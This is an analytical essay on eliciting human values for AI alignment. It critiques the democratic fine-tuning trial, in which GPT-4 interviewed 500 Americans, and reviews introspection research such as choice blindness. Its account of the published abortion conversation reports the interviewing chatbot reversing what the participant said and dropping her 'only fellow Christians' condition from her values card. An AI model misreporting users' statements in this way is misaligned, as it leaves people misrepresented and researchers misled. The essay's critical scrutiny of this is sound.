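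Embeddings only produce a shortlist. Texts about the same subject can have similar embeddings even when they recommend opposite things, so a language model compares the shortlisted cards. The cards count as the same only if the answer to all four of these questions is yes.

| Question | Hannah and Omar |
|---|---|
| Would someone told to follow one list attend to exactly the same things as someone told to follow the other? | Not quite, because only Omar's list includes hugs |
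| Would each author feel that the other's card fully captures what they care about? | Omar might miss the hugs |
| Do the cards have roughly the same level of detail? | Yes |
| Would both authors see any difference as an oversight, and agree to correct both cards in the same way? | It depends on what Hannah thinks of hugs |

Hannah might say that of course she'd have hugged him. Or she might say that a hug would have forced Daniel to comfort her, which she was trying to avoid. In the first case she forgot something, and in the second she and Omar disagree about how to apologise. The system doesn't ask her, so the language model has to guess her answer from her card.

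If the model finds that the cards match, the system shows Omar Hannah's card and asks how well it represents what he cares about. Otherwise, Omar's card joins the pool.

An earlier version of the rule, in *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, treated two values as identical if they would lead to the same choices in the same situation. The newer rule is better because it compares what people attend to. Two of the people interviewed about kidney patients chose the same patient for different reasons, so they could easily choose differently in the next case.

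But the order in which cards arrive still affects the result. Suppose the model matches card A with card B, and B with C, but not A with C. If B enters the pool first, A and C both merge into it, and the three people produce one value. If A enters first, B merges into it and C stays separate, so the same three people produce two values. The 2023 system also searched for duplicates in the background, which may have caught some of these cases.

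### What the 95% means

After the process, Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants about the merged cards, and 95% felt their card represented them well. They think further adjustments could raise this to 99%.

This is evidence that merging cards didn't upset many people, but much weaker evidence that people who shared a card shared a value. Omar never saw the card with the hugs on it, so he couldn't compare the two. He had just spent several minutes discussing apologies when the program showed him a sensible, confidently worded card about apologies. He could sincerely say that it represented him well without noticing what was missing.

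The cards are also designed to be easy to accept. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* says that the language model's wording makes it easier for people with different ideologies to embrace the same card. That may help them find common ground, but it makes their acceptance less informative, since people who don't share a value will also accept a card that suits everybody.

In the conversation that Klingefjord and colleagues published, the participant accepted a card called "Religious Adherence", which tells ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. "Yes exactly," she said, as long as the user is a Christian. She said that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card wouldn't guide interactions with all users, although the project was collecting values for a model that everyone would use. It asked twice more whether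 she was satisfied. She finally answered yes, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value. The card shown in the transcript doesn't mention her condition. If a survey counted her as well represented, it would leave out her objection to using the card with people of other faiths.

Even if the 95% figure is accurate, the remaining 5% can affect many cards. The trial's 500 participants ended up with 85 cards, or about six people per card. If every card represented exactly six people, and each person independently had a 5% chance of feeling misrepresented, about 26% of the cards (1 − 0.95⁶) would leave at least one person feeling misrepresented.

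The 95% figure would be easier to interpret with a control group who saw a card that the system had judged similar but not the same. If 90% of that group also felt well represented, 95% for the real matches would mean very little. Better still, participants could see their own original card beside the merged one, without knowing which was which, and say what was missing from each.

A stricter test would look at what people do with the cards. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* notes that people who endorse a card may not endorse a model trained to follow it. The institute planned to generate answers from the cards and ask people whether those answers reflected their values as they had meant them. You could also run this test without a chatbot, by giving Hannah's card to a stranger, having him plan an apology to Omar's sister, and asking Omar what he'd change. If Omar says, "He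 never goes near her," that would show that the card left out the hugs.

### How general a card should be

Whether Hannah and Omar match also depends on how much detail the cards contain. There are at least four ways to write down what Hannah looked for.

| Wording | What a stranger could do with it | Who would share it |
|---|---|---|
| The corner table at the back, where Daniel can be angry | Book that table | Hannah |
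| Places where someone I've hurt can be angry without being overheard | Choose where to apologise | People who care how others receive an apology |
| Ways to give people room in difficult conversations | Choose a walk, a drive or a restaurant, after working out what "room" means | Many more people |
| Kindness | Hardly anything | Nearly everyone |

According to the textbook, CAPs should leave room for several contexts but still give a person accurate instructions. That rules out the first and last rows. To choose between the middle two, you can go back to Hannah's other examples, the walk with her sister and the drive home. If those are real, the third wording describes something she does, but if she could remember only the apology, it would describe a wider habit than you have evidence for.

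The best wording also depends on its purpose. If Hannah wants to tell Daniel what she was trying to do, the second wording is better. Someone looking for people to train as mediators would probably prefer the third, and could ask each person for details later.

Klingefjord and colleagues count it as an advantage that a language model can adjust how specific the cards are. But then the number of values found in a population, and how many people share each one, depend partly on that setting. Very broad cards would have made the 500 participants seem to share a handful of values and agree about almost everything, while very narrow ones might have produced nearly 500 different values. Similarly, the Ugandan banana farmers' disagreement about disease resistance disappeared when the researchers merged two codes. OpenAI gives a similar warning about CoVal, its collection of crowd-written rubrics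 for judging AI answers, saying that different ways of aggregating people's views produce different rubrics and scores.

Matched cards must have roughly the same level of detail, so Hannah's card can't be merged into "Kindness". The requirement doesn't set what that level should be. A broader card also doesn't necessarily contain more wisdom. The Meaning Alignment Institute distinguishes general values from comprehensive ones, which take more considerations into account. "Kindness" is more general than Hannah's card because it leaves out the details. A more comprehensive card would add some, such as how to tell whether an angry friend wants to be left alone or wants a hug.

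Everyone's original card is therefore worth keeping after the matching, with a link to the shared one. This keeps Omar's mention of hugs on record and lets anyone who needs broader or narrower groups match the cards again without repeating 500 interviews.

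## How accurate people's reports of their criteria are

According to Hannah's card, she looked for places where Daniel could be angry without anyone overhearing. She accepts the card, and a stranger could follow it, but it could still be wrong about that Thursday. Perhaps she ruled out her flat because she didn't feel like tidying it, and only decided later that the apology was the reason. Asking her again wouldn't settle this, because she may sincerely believe this explanation. Some well-known experiments suggest that people can be sincerely wrong about why they chose something.

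### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes, including those behind their choices. In the studies they reviewed, some people hadn't noticed what influenced them, some hadn't noticed their response to it, and some hadn't noticed the connection between the two.

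Nisbett and Wilson's best-known example is a fake consumer survey in a shopping mall. Passers-by compared four pairs of stockings without knowing that the pairs were identical. According to PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, they preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by four to one. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the researchers asked directly whether position had mattered. They gave all sorts of other reasons. Nisbett and Wilson think people who explain a choice are mostly working out what would plausibly lead someone to make it, as an onlooker would.

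Philosophers and psychologists still argue about what the stocking experiment shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) contends that sceptics have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal here. A shopper's choice can be affected by things she didn't attend to. If she said she picked her pair because it was the softest, she was wrong about the stockings, since all four pairs were equally soft, but she may have been right that she was feeling for softness. Position could have affected how soft each pair seemed to her, or when she stopped comparing.

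If so, an interviewer who wrote down "softness" would have a fair record of her criterion, but a poor explanation of why she chose that pair. We can't tell from the survey whether this happened, because nobody recorded what shoppers were feeling for, and some may have made up their reasons on the spot. The test was also unusual because the stockings were identical, so the choice had to depend on something irrelevant to their qualities.

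### Explaining the wrong face

The survey also couldn't show that any particular shopper was mistaken, since some people would have picked the pair on the right anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to show when an individual was mistaken. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. Three times per person, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

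People noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 trials (13%). Even when the researchers counted everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed something, the figure was no more than 26%. People noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but no more often when the two faces were less alike. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

After the faces were swapped, most people explained a choice they hadn't made. Raters who didn't know which explanations were for swapped faces found those explanations just as specific, emotional and certain as the rest. Some people cited features that only the wrong face had. For example, one person who had picked a blonde woman said it was because of her dark hair. Other explanations must have been about the original face, such as praise for the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the swapped photograph.

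This is strong evidence that people can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice, and that an interviewer can't spot such reasons by how confident or detailed they sound. It doesn't establish the more radical reading that Johansson and colleagues mention, on which people normally invent their reasons even when nobody has tricked them, because invented reasons can sound like accurate ones without being the norm. Many of the explanations were also general enough to fit either face, so a person could have been right about her criterion and wrong about which photograph met it.

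Hannah would surely notice if you wrongly told her she had taken Daniel to the tapas bar. She had a reason to remember the evening, whereas people in the experiment often chose within seconds, with nothing at stake. But she would probably be less likely to notice if you swapped one of her reasons, since she had already agreed with your suggestion that she wanted the evening to feel "special".

### Choice blindness with a better question

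When people are handed a photograph and asked why they chose it, the easiest answer is to describe the photograph. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, therefore repeated the experiment with 30 students and changed the interview. For two of the three swapped faces, the experimenter asked the usual question. For the other, he kept the photograph face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes guiding the student to recall the moment of choosing, without ever asking "why". The student then turned over the photograph.

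Students detected 20 of 25 swaps after the guided interview (80%) and 16 of 48 after the usual question (33%). The guided students detected more even though they had gone up to 45 minutes without seeing the face, compared with about two seconds in the usual procedure. But students objected as soon as they saw the wrong face in only 8 of the 25 guided trials and 5 of the other 48. The other detections came in the discussion at the end, when students said they had noticed something or picked out the swapped photograph, sometimes after the experimenter had explained the trick.

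The interviewer also knew which photographs were swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues considered using an interviewer who didn't know, but decided against it, partly to stay close to the original procedure. They checked that he never suggested anything about the faces. He could still have spent longer helping students picture a face when he knew the photographs had been swapped. Using an interviewer who didn't know would have ruled this out.

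A bigger problem is that the experiment tested whether students remembered the face, not whether they knew why they had chosen it. A student could remember a face perfectly and still be wrong about what attracted her. Petitmengin and colleagues argue that students who could recall the moment of choosing so well were probably also describing their choice reliably, which is plausible but indirect evidence. They briefly suggest a more direct test, recording eye movements to check whether someone who says she looked at the left-hand photograph first really did.

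The interviews suggest another reason to avoid "Why did you choose her?". In 18 interviews, Petitmengin and colleagues could tell whether the student had decided by finding a face she preferred or by ruling one out, and the two were equally common. One student chose a photograph because the woman in the other had irregular eyes. A student who decides this way has no good answer to a question about the face she chose, because her reason was about the one she rejected. Similarly, Hannah chose the Lebanese restaurant mostly because of what was wrong with her flat.

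### How researchers fit weights to choices

To check whether people report their criteria accurately, researchers need a measure of what guided people's choices that doesn't depend on those reports. One approach is to have a person make many choices, calculate how much weight each attribute must have had to produce them, and compare these fitted weights with the weights the person reports.

Suppose someone is choosing between pairs of flats, each with a score from 0 to 1 for light and for size. In the standard model, the value V of a flat is each score multiplied by its weight, added together. The probability that she chooses flat A over flat B is

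P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

where β describes how consistently she picks the flat with the higher value. If β is zero, she is tossing a coin. If it is very large, she almost never picks the worse flat.

Suppose flat A scores 0.9 for light and 0.3 for size, flat B scores 0.4 and 0.8, and β is 5. If her weights are 0.8 for light and 0.2 for size, A is worth 0.78 and B 0.48, so she picks A with a probability of 82%. If her weights are reversed, the probability is 18%. Picking A is therefore about 4.5 times as probable under the first set of weights. One choice is weak evidence, but if she faced ten such pairs and always took the brighter flat, the ratio would be over three million to one. A computer searches for the weights that best fit the whole series of choices.

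This works only if the attributes vary separately. If every light flat were also large, no number of choices could show whether she cared about light or size. The model must also match how people choose. Many studies in the 1970s and 1980s used models in which everybody weighs every attribute, so they probably misjudged how well people know themselves. Someone who looks only at light and says so may appear wrong if the model also gives size some weight.

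### Stated weights against fitted weights

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, allowed for such shortcuts. Each participant made 100 choices between two options with nine attributes. In two studies the options were imaginary homes to rent, which varied in attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third the options were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. After making their choices, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute.

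Participants also said whether they had used each of three shortcuts: going by a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute they cared about, or considering only which option was better on an attribute, not by how much. These shortcuts combine into six possible ways of choosing. One is the full weighing-up that earlier researchers had assumed everyone used, but only 40% of participants chose that way.

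| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between stated and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Identified their whole method correctly (17% by chance) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

People knew much more about which attributes had mattered than about how they had combined them. Decision scientists underestimated how accurately people had reported the weights. When Morris, Carlson and colleagues described the first two studies to 147 decision scientists, their average prediction for the correlation was 0.44, and only three predicted a figure as high as 0.80. Senior faculty were furthest off, with an average prediction of 0.32.

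A correlation shows whether someone has the pattern of weights right, but not their size. A person whose stated weights were all twice the fitted ones would still have a correlation of 1. So the researchers also measured the average gap between stated and fitted weights, on a scale from −1 to 1. It was 0.13 and 0.12 for homes and 0.21 for films.

Agreement between people's stated weights and the fitted weights doesn't prove that they knew their criteria through introspection. They might have noticed that they kept choosing the bigger home and concluded that size mattered to them, as an observer could. To test this, the team showed each participant's choices to another person and paid these observers more the more accurately they described how the participant had chosen. The observers' stated weights had an average correlation with the fitted weights of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films,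 well below the participants' own correlations. Observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the participant.

So people knew something about their choices that a well-motivated observer couldn't work out. Morris, Carlson and colleagues acknowledge that this knowledge might not have come from introspection. Someone who remembers hating a small flat, for example, has evidence about herself that the observer lacks. But people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, which we wouldn't expect if they were relying on such memories.

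### What the agreement doesn't show

These are the best results so far for anyone who wants to ask people about their criteria, but the task was easier than Hannah's interview because participants rated a list of nine attributes that they had just seen 100 times. The researchers didn't score whether participants could name their criteria without the list. They did first ask participants to describe their choices in their own words, but left those descriptions out of the published analysis. They also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, which few people do when making everyday choices.

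A fitted weight also can't show whether a criterion is non-instrumental, because two people can give the same weight to light for different reasons. The result supports people's reports of which features they used, but there is still no independent check on the questions about clones and about benefits that come anyway.

People's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the many traits the researchers tested, including reasoning ability, attention and how much insight people thought they had into themselves, reliably predicted who would be accurate. An interviewer therefore can't pick out good informants by asking people how well they know themselves. To test whether people can learn to report their criteria more accurately, *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* proposes training some of them to attend to what goes on in their minds and checking whether their stated weights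 move closer to the fitted ones.

A recent student thesis reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes, and then rank the attributes. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that had counted most in their choices, compared with the 11% expected from picking at random. But 27 choices are very few for estimating nine weights. Morris, Carlson and colleagues ran simulations before their studies and found that they needed about 100. Comparing only the top attribute is also a harsh test, because someone who cares almost equally about taste and price will fail it if the estimated weights put the two in the wrong order. The longer task should be repeated with food before concluding that people's reports of how they choose food are inaccurate.

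When stated and fitted weights disagree, the fitted weights may be wrong. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) consider a person who has several priorities and makes a series of comparisons. Some priorities concern the whole pattern of choices. For example, someone deciding whom a runaway trolley should spare may want to avoid harming one group disproportionately, so what she wants in one case depends on what happens in the others. Flanigan and Si prove that when people compare cases one at a time, their answers can show no trace of the strongest priorities of this kind. If the person in the example said she cared about proportionality, a researcher who trusted the fitted weights would wrongly conclude that she was deceiving herself.

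When priorities conflict, people may have no settled answer. Someone who has to choose between her mother and a thousand strangers may give an arbitrary answer if she must give one, and a model will still turn it into a weight. Flanigan and Si suggest letting people say that they are undecided, and in their simulations this often made it much quicker to learn what a person cared about. An interviewer can likewise record "she couldn't say" instead of pressing her to choose.

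### The criteria people leave out

People's reports of their criteria can be accurate but incomplete. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked people to list their objectives for an important decision of their own, then showed them a longer list and asked which objectives were relevant. Across three studies, people had left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as relevant. They rated the missing objectives almost as important as the ones they had listed.

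Some of this is probably an effect of the list, since it is hard to look at "good relations with colleagues" and say that it doesn't matter. But people are unlikely to have endorsed half their objectives just to be polite, and query theory, which holds that early considerations block later ones, gives a reason to expect people to leave out objectives that matter to them.

How to interpret a gap in someone's list of criteria depends on what the interviewer is trying to find out. Suppose you show Hannah a list of other people's criteria for a difficult dinner, and she says, "Somewhere he could get home from easily. Yes, of course." She may well care about that, and if so, it belongs in a description of what matters to her. But if she never thought of Daniel's journey on the Thursday, it wasn't one of the criteria she chose by. It's better to keep one list of what she named unprompted and another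 of what she recognised than to add the new criterion to the first list as though she had used it.

### When the question directs attention

People can also give different answers to questions that mean the same thing. Some of the most dramatic cases involve protected values, which people say they would never trade for any benefit. In *Attending to Moral Values*, Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues describe experiments on whether people with such values care how much harm is done. In one series, participants considered a harmful act, X, and twice as much of it, 2X. The table shows how often their answers depended on the amount.

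| | "Is it less wrong for X to happen than for 2X?" | "Is it worse for 2X to happen than for X?" |
|---|---|---|
| People with a protected value | 38% | 84% |
| People without one | 48% | 74% |

The two questions are logically equivalent, but Iliev and colleagues think they direct attention to different things. In their account, "less wrong" makes people think of not doing X at all, and compared with that, the amount hardly matters. "Worse" makes people assume that some harm will happen anyway, so they think about how much. The wording made the most difference to people with a protected value. An interviewer who asked only the first question would conclude that they follow a rule whatever the consequences, while one who asked only the second would conclude that they care more about consequences than anyone else does.

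In a second experiment, participants considered opening a dam, which would kill two species of fish but save twenty. Some first said whether they would open it, then gave the largest loss they would accept. In this group, those with a protected value against killing fish species accepted smaller losses than those without one. Another group skipped the yes-or-no question and considered a series of possible losses, from 2 species to 18. There, those with the protected value were more willing to open the dam than those without it. Baron and Ritov failed to replicate this result in an internet experiment, and Iliev and colleagues don't know why, so the reversal may not be real.

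Comparisons can have a similar effect. Participants read about an official deciding whether to give a vaccine that would kill 480 children but prevent a disease that would kill 600. When people judged one decision by itself, those with protected values were less likely to approve of causing harm. When they saw both decisions on the same page, people with and without protected values strongly preferred vaccination.

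People may still have stable criteria that don't depend on the question. Iliev and colleagues also report a test in which people named the colour of printed words as fast as they could. Those who considered abortion an important issue were slower when the words were about abortion, whichever side they took, and later remembered more of those words. What they cared about caught their attention even though it was irrelevant to the task. This somewhat supports Edelman's assumption that attention reveals what people care about.

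The people who answered the two questions differently probably cared both about not doing harm and about how much harm happens, and each question brought out one of these concerns. If so, the answer to a single question is more often incomplete than false. For Hannah's flat, you could ask her both what was wrong with having Daniel there and what she thought would happen if he came. She might answer the first by saying that he shouldn't have to be a polite guest while she apologised, and the second by saying that he would forgive her too quickly. You would want to record both answers, with the question that produced each.

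### Checks an interviewer can run

The easiest check is a second interview a few weeks later, with someone who hasn't seen the first record. If Hannah again says that she rejected her flat because Daniel would have had to be polite, she didn't just make up the reason on the spot and then forget it. She may still have made it up and remembered it, since she has already told the story at least once. Asking about a different choice in the same context is more informative. If she has since apologised to her sister, the new interviewer can ask how she picked the time and place, without mentioning restaurants or privacy.

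A prediction test is harder to pass by repeating a story. You could write ten new pairs of places for a difficult conversation, have a stranger use Hannah's card to predict which she would pick from each, and then let her choose. A stranger guessing at random would get eight or more right only about 5% of the time. If the private places were always cheaper, Hannah could pick them all just to save money, so about half of them should cost more than the alternative.

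A good score still doesn't show that the card adds anything to what her past choices reveal, since an observer who knew only those choices might do just as well. To check this, a second stranger can make the same predictions from a list of places she has chosen before, without the card or her reasons, and the two scores can be compared. The test can also check whether a criterion is non-instrumental by including some pairs in which she already has the benefit, such as Daniel's forgiveness. Her choices would be hypothetical, so a real booking should count for more.

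You can find omissions by showing people a list of other people's criteria after they have finished their own. Mixing in a few that you have good reason to think are irrelevant to them helps you judge how far to trust their ticks. If Hannah ticks "somewhere with parking" although neither she nor Daniel drives, that is a reason to be more sceptical of her other ticks.

To test how much a person's approval of a record means, an interviewer can read her criteria back to her after the interview with one replaced by something plausible that she never said, such as "somewhere that would impress him". If she objects, her approval of the rest is stronger evidence that the record is accurate. The same test would show whether participants check the cards a chatbot writes for them, and a program could easily choose at random who sees the altered version.

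The test should include true summaries as well as false ones, because people sometimes reject what they really wanted. In the choice-blindness experiments in *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people confidently rejected the face they had wanted when they had reached it through the wrong movement. Suppose you show 100 people a true summary and 100 people a false one. If 95 accept the true summary and 60 accept the false one, only 61% of the accepted summaries would be true (95 out of 155). If only 10 accept the false one, 90% would be true (95 out of 105).

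The test can do harm if people come to believe the false summary. Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom found that people who had missed a swap often remembered choosing the picture they had rejected. You can reduce this risk by saving the original record first, planting only one false criterion, and correcting it before the person leaves. You may not need to deceive anyone. In a thesis at Lund University, Vogel reports that people kept missing false feedback even when he had told them to look for it. So you can tell Hannah that one line of her summary may be wrong and ask her to find it.

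## A trial of the interview with 500 Americans

The largest trial of Edelman's interview so far used none of these checks. Klingefjord and colleagues ran it in 2023 with a grant from OpenAI and published the results in 2024. They recruited 500 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The group matched the American population in age, sex and political affiliation. GPT-4 interviewed the participants, who then answered a survey about the interview.

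### What participants did

Each participant picked one of three messages that someone might send to ChatGPT. In the first, a Christian girl says she is considering an abortion and asks what she should do. In the second, a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework asks how to make him behave. In the third, someone asks which weapons the rioters used in the January 6th, 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The researchers chose these messages because they divide people.

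Participants told the chatbot what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. The chatbot then wrote a values card, which they could edit until they were satisfied. The median participant took 15 minutes, but this included judging three short stories for the moral graph, so the interview itself was shorter. Petitmengin's interviewer spent at least 17 minutes on a single choice between two photographs.

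The trial also changed the starting point of Edelman's interview from a choice the person had made to one that ChatGPT would have to make. The chatbot could ask about participants' own lives, but mainly to help them explain what ChatGPT should look for. Most parents can remember an argument about homework. It's harder to think of a relevant memory for the question about weapons, though someone might recall telling a colleague about a disputed news story.

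Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the best values for a language model may differ from those for a person in the same position, such as a therapist. Their definition of a CAP makes the problem worse, because it depends on how a person values paying attention to something herself, and here ChatGPT is the one paying attention. You may want your surgeon to watch the blood pressure monitor without thinking that watching monitors is part of a good life. Some of the cards may describe what people want from an adviser rather than the criteria they use in their own choices.

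### Reaching a card and feeling represented

About 485 of the 500 participants (97%) reached a values card. This is good evidence that most people can get through the interview without training, including people who begin with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". The completion rate doesn't measure whether the cards were right, because the chatbot itself decides when it has enough information and then writes the card.

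Such a high figure is a little suspicious. In its 2023 report on the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute concedes in a footnote that there isn't always a value beneath a rule. When there isn't, the chatbot tends to find something else that matters to the person. Someone who was repeating what her friends say about abortion could therefore leave with a card about kindness. She might like the card, and it might be true of her, but it wouldn't explain her first answer.

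According to Klingefjord and colleagues, 89.1% of participants felt well represented. The survey question was whether the values people had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. It covered both a person's own card and other people's cards that they had approved, so someone with a mediocre card could still say yes. The 3% who never reached a card may not have taken the survey, but counting all of them as dissatisfied would only lower the figure to about 86%.

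The Meaning Alignment Institute also reports that 71% of participants said the process clarified their thinking, and that they left with a better idea of what was important to them. This helps the participants but makes the cards harder to interpret. Several people in the kidney study changed their minds about which facts mattered while explaining their reasons. Something similar may have happened here, so a card could accurately describe what someone believed at the end of the interview without showing what had guided her choices until then. Telling the two apart requires some evidence of her earlier choices.

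High satisfaction may not last, either. The Meaning Alignment Institute expects it to fall once the results have consequences that some people dislike.

### Did the chatbot get beneath slogans?

Klingefjord and colleagues hoped that asking people about their own choices would get past political slogans. To test this, they had a language model rate how ideological each participant's first answer was, from 1 to 5. They told it to look for answers that echoed political talking points, passed strong judgement on other people's lives or tried to persuade the reader. They then sorted participants into three groups, from not ideological to very ideological, and found no correlation between how ideological a group was and how well represented its members felt.

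They argue that strongly ideological participants might have been expected to see the process as a dishonest attempt to convert them. Since these participants felt as well represented as everyone else, the chatbot had presumably found something they really cared about.

There are at least two other explanations. Nearly nine in ten people were satisfied, which left little dissatisfaction for ideology to predict. Ideological participants might also have been satisfied because the chatbot had simply put their ideology into gentler words. The researchers could have checked this by rating the finished cards on the same scale as the first answers, but they report ratings only for the first answers. If a card scored as high as the answer it came from, the interview hadn't got past the participant's ideology.

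They limit their claim to well-meaning participants, and say that keeping out malicious ones would take other measures.

### A conversation about abortion

Klingefjord and colleagues published one full conversation, with the participant whose first answer about abortion the model rated most ideological. She wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want and not have the abortion. She said that life is sacred to God, that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and that abortion would be murder. The researchers present the conversation as a successful example of gathering a participant's CAPs.

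The chatbot asked her to describe a decision she had based on these beliefs, and she cited the commandment against killing. When it asked again, this time for a difficult decision her faith had guided, she described a time in college when she thought she was pregnant. She said she was already a Christian then but would have had an abortion, because she was more concerned about herself.

This wasn't what the chatbot had asked for, because her faith hadn't guided her and, since she only thought she was pregnant, she may never have had to choose. A good interviewer would have asked for another example. Instead, the chatbot told her that she had been torn between her situation and her faith, which she hadn't said, and asked what she pays attention to when she thinks about that time now. From then on, they discussed how she remembers the episode rather than what she attended to during it.

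She said that she thinks of how others would feel, had been scared and worried, and "did not fully consider the full outcome" of her actions. The chatbot concluded that, when she makes decisions, she pays attention to her fear and worry, considers other people's feelings and reflects on the full outcomes. The last point reversed what she had said, but she didn't correct it, perhaps because the new version was more flattering.

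The chatbot asked whether these things opened up new possibilities, and she said they would if she remembered to look to the Bible. It then asked whether consulting the Bible made her more confident and more aligned with her values. She said yes to both, repeating the chatbot's wording almost exactly.

The chatbot then produced the "Religious Adherence" card, which has four items.

| What ChatGPT should attend to | Where it came from | Does she value it for its own sake? |
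|---|---|---|
| Situations where the user's religious beliefs guide decisions | The chatbot had asked for a decision in which her faith guided her | It describes when to use the card, so the question hardly applies |
| Feelings of loyalty and blessing when following religious principles | Neither of them had mentioned loyalty or blessing | Unknown, because the chatbot never asked whether she would obey without these feelings |
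| Actions that align with the user's religious beliefs | The chatbot's first reply mentioned aligning actions with religious teachings | Plausibly, if she values obeying God for its own sake |
| Consequences of not adhering to religious beliefs | She had said that she once failed to consider the outcome of her actions | It suggests that she obeys in order to avoid something bad |

Only the last item clearly comes from something she said about her own decisions, and it is the one most likely to be instrumental. The third item is the best candidate for a non-instrumental criterion. The chatbot could have asked whether she would still want to keep the commandment if God would forgive her whatever she did. If she would, she probably isn't obeying just to avoid punishment.

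Klingefjord and colleagues write that their attentional policies are "never nebulous, ambiguous, or vapid", but these four come close. A stranger following the card would have to know what the user's religion requires before he could look for anything, and two Christians could disagree about that.

The card also leaves out the baby. She mentioned its pain and its soul in her first answer, and she seems to care about both for their own sake. An interviewer might have asked, "When you think about the baby, what would you want this girl to notice?" Her concern for how others would feel, which she raised later without prompting, isn't on the card either. Both concerns are more specific than religious adherence, and people who don't share her religion could understand them.

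### The objection

The participant approved the card only for use with fellow Christians. The chatbot tried to reassure her that ChatGPT would respect other users' religions in the same way, which was what she objected to. She said she couldn't encourage anyone to follow a false religion because that would be a lie.

The chatbot eventually got her to agree to the card by asking her to think only about her own interactions with ChatGPT, but it never changed the card.

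Her objection is probably the best evidence in the conversation of the criteria she uses to make choices. She raised it unprompted, kept to it through two attempts to reassure her, and gave a reason. An interviewer could have asked what she attends to when a friend of another faith asks her for advice, and her answer might have led to a card about honesty.

The chatbot could at least have recorded "when the user is a Christian" as the context. The researchers do collect contexts for their moral graph, but a language model generates them from the original question to ChatGPT, so a limit that the participant sets herself may never get into the record.

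This is one hard conversation, so it can't show how often the chatbot made such mistakes. But she submitted a card, so she presumably counts towards the 97%, and perhaps among the people who felt well represented. To find out how common the problem is, two coders could mark what the chatbot had named first in a random sample of the conversations.

### Cards from other scenarios

The researchers wanted each card to be useful beyond the question that prompted it. They showed participants a mix of cards from the scenario they had picked and the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply in their own scenario. Participants selected 38.2% of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3% of the cards from the others. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalise, because participants should have rejected the cards from other scenarios if each card suited only one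 situation.

Vague cards would produce the same result. A card about listening carefully to the user would suit the girl, the parent and the person asking about the riot equally well. But participants rejected more than 60% of the cards they saw, so the cards can't have been so bland that everyone accepted them. The cards also varied somewhat. In 60 conversations about the abortion question, participants mentioned that they had had or considered an abortion, and these conversations produced 20 distinct cards. The most common card came up in only 22% of those conversations.

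The way the researchers picked the cards is a bigger problem. Their program took the 12 cards with the most votes per showing and the 12 newest cards. From these, it showed each participant the six most similar to their own card. For example, a participant who said that the girl should talk to an older woman she trusts might see a parenting card about role models, but probably not one about limiting screen time.

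The cards a participant saw from other scenarios mostly resembled what she had already said about her own. The test shows that people accept such cards about as readily as cards from their own scenario, but not that a typical card about homework would help someone answer a question about abortion.

The result is also in tension with the paper's claim that values depend heavily on context and that parenting and medicine have special values of their own. If that's right, parenting cards should do at least slightly better than the others on the parenting question. They may well do better, but sorting the cards by similarity would tend to hide the advantage.

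A fairer test would show people randomly chosen cards from all three scenarios, ideally with a few deliberately bland ones mixed in, such as "Be helpful and considerate." If people chose the bland cards as often as the real ones, the real cards would probably be transferring because they are vague. If they chose the real cards more often, and about equally across scenarios, that would be good evidence that the cards are general.

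### The comparison with pol.is

Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two comparison studies on pol.is, a platform where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. Each had 300 participants, again representative of the United States. One study repeated Collective Constitutional AI, using the first 25 of the original starting statements and the same invitation to help pick rules for a chatbot. The other asked how ChatGPT should respond to the Christian girl, and its starting statements were 25 first answers from the main trial.

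The interview process scored higher than pol.is on every survey question the researchers considered relevant. Participants rated, among other things, whether their contributions expressed what they cared about and whether they trusted the process. In the main trial, 70.3% of participants agreed they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for other participants.

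The second pol.is study is the better comparison because it asked about one of the same scenarios, but the two groups had very different experiences. The interviewed group spent several minutes with a chatbot that thanked them for their answers, remembered what they had said and usually wrote something for them at the end. The pol.is group voted on strangers' short statements, many of which were presumably the kind of slogan the interview was supposed to get past. Given these differences, the interviewed group was likely to feel better represented.

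The comparison therefore can't show whether asking people what they attend to helped. To test this, a third group could have talked to an equally friendly chatbot that asked for their opinions and summarised them on a card. If that group had felt just as well represented, the result would be due to the conversation rather than Edelman's theory of values.

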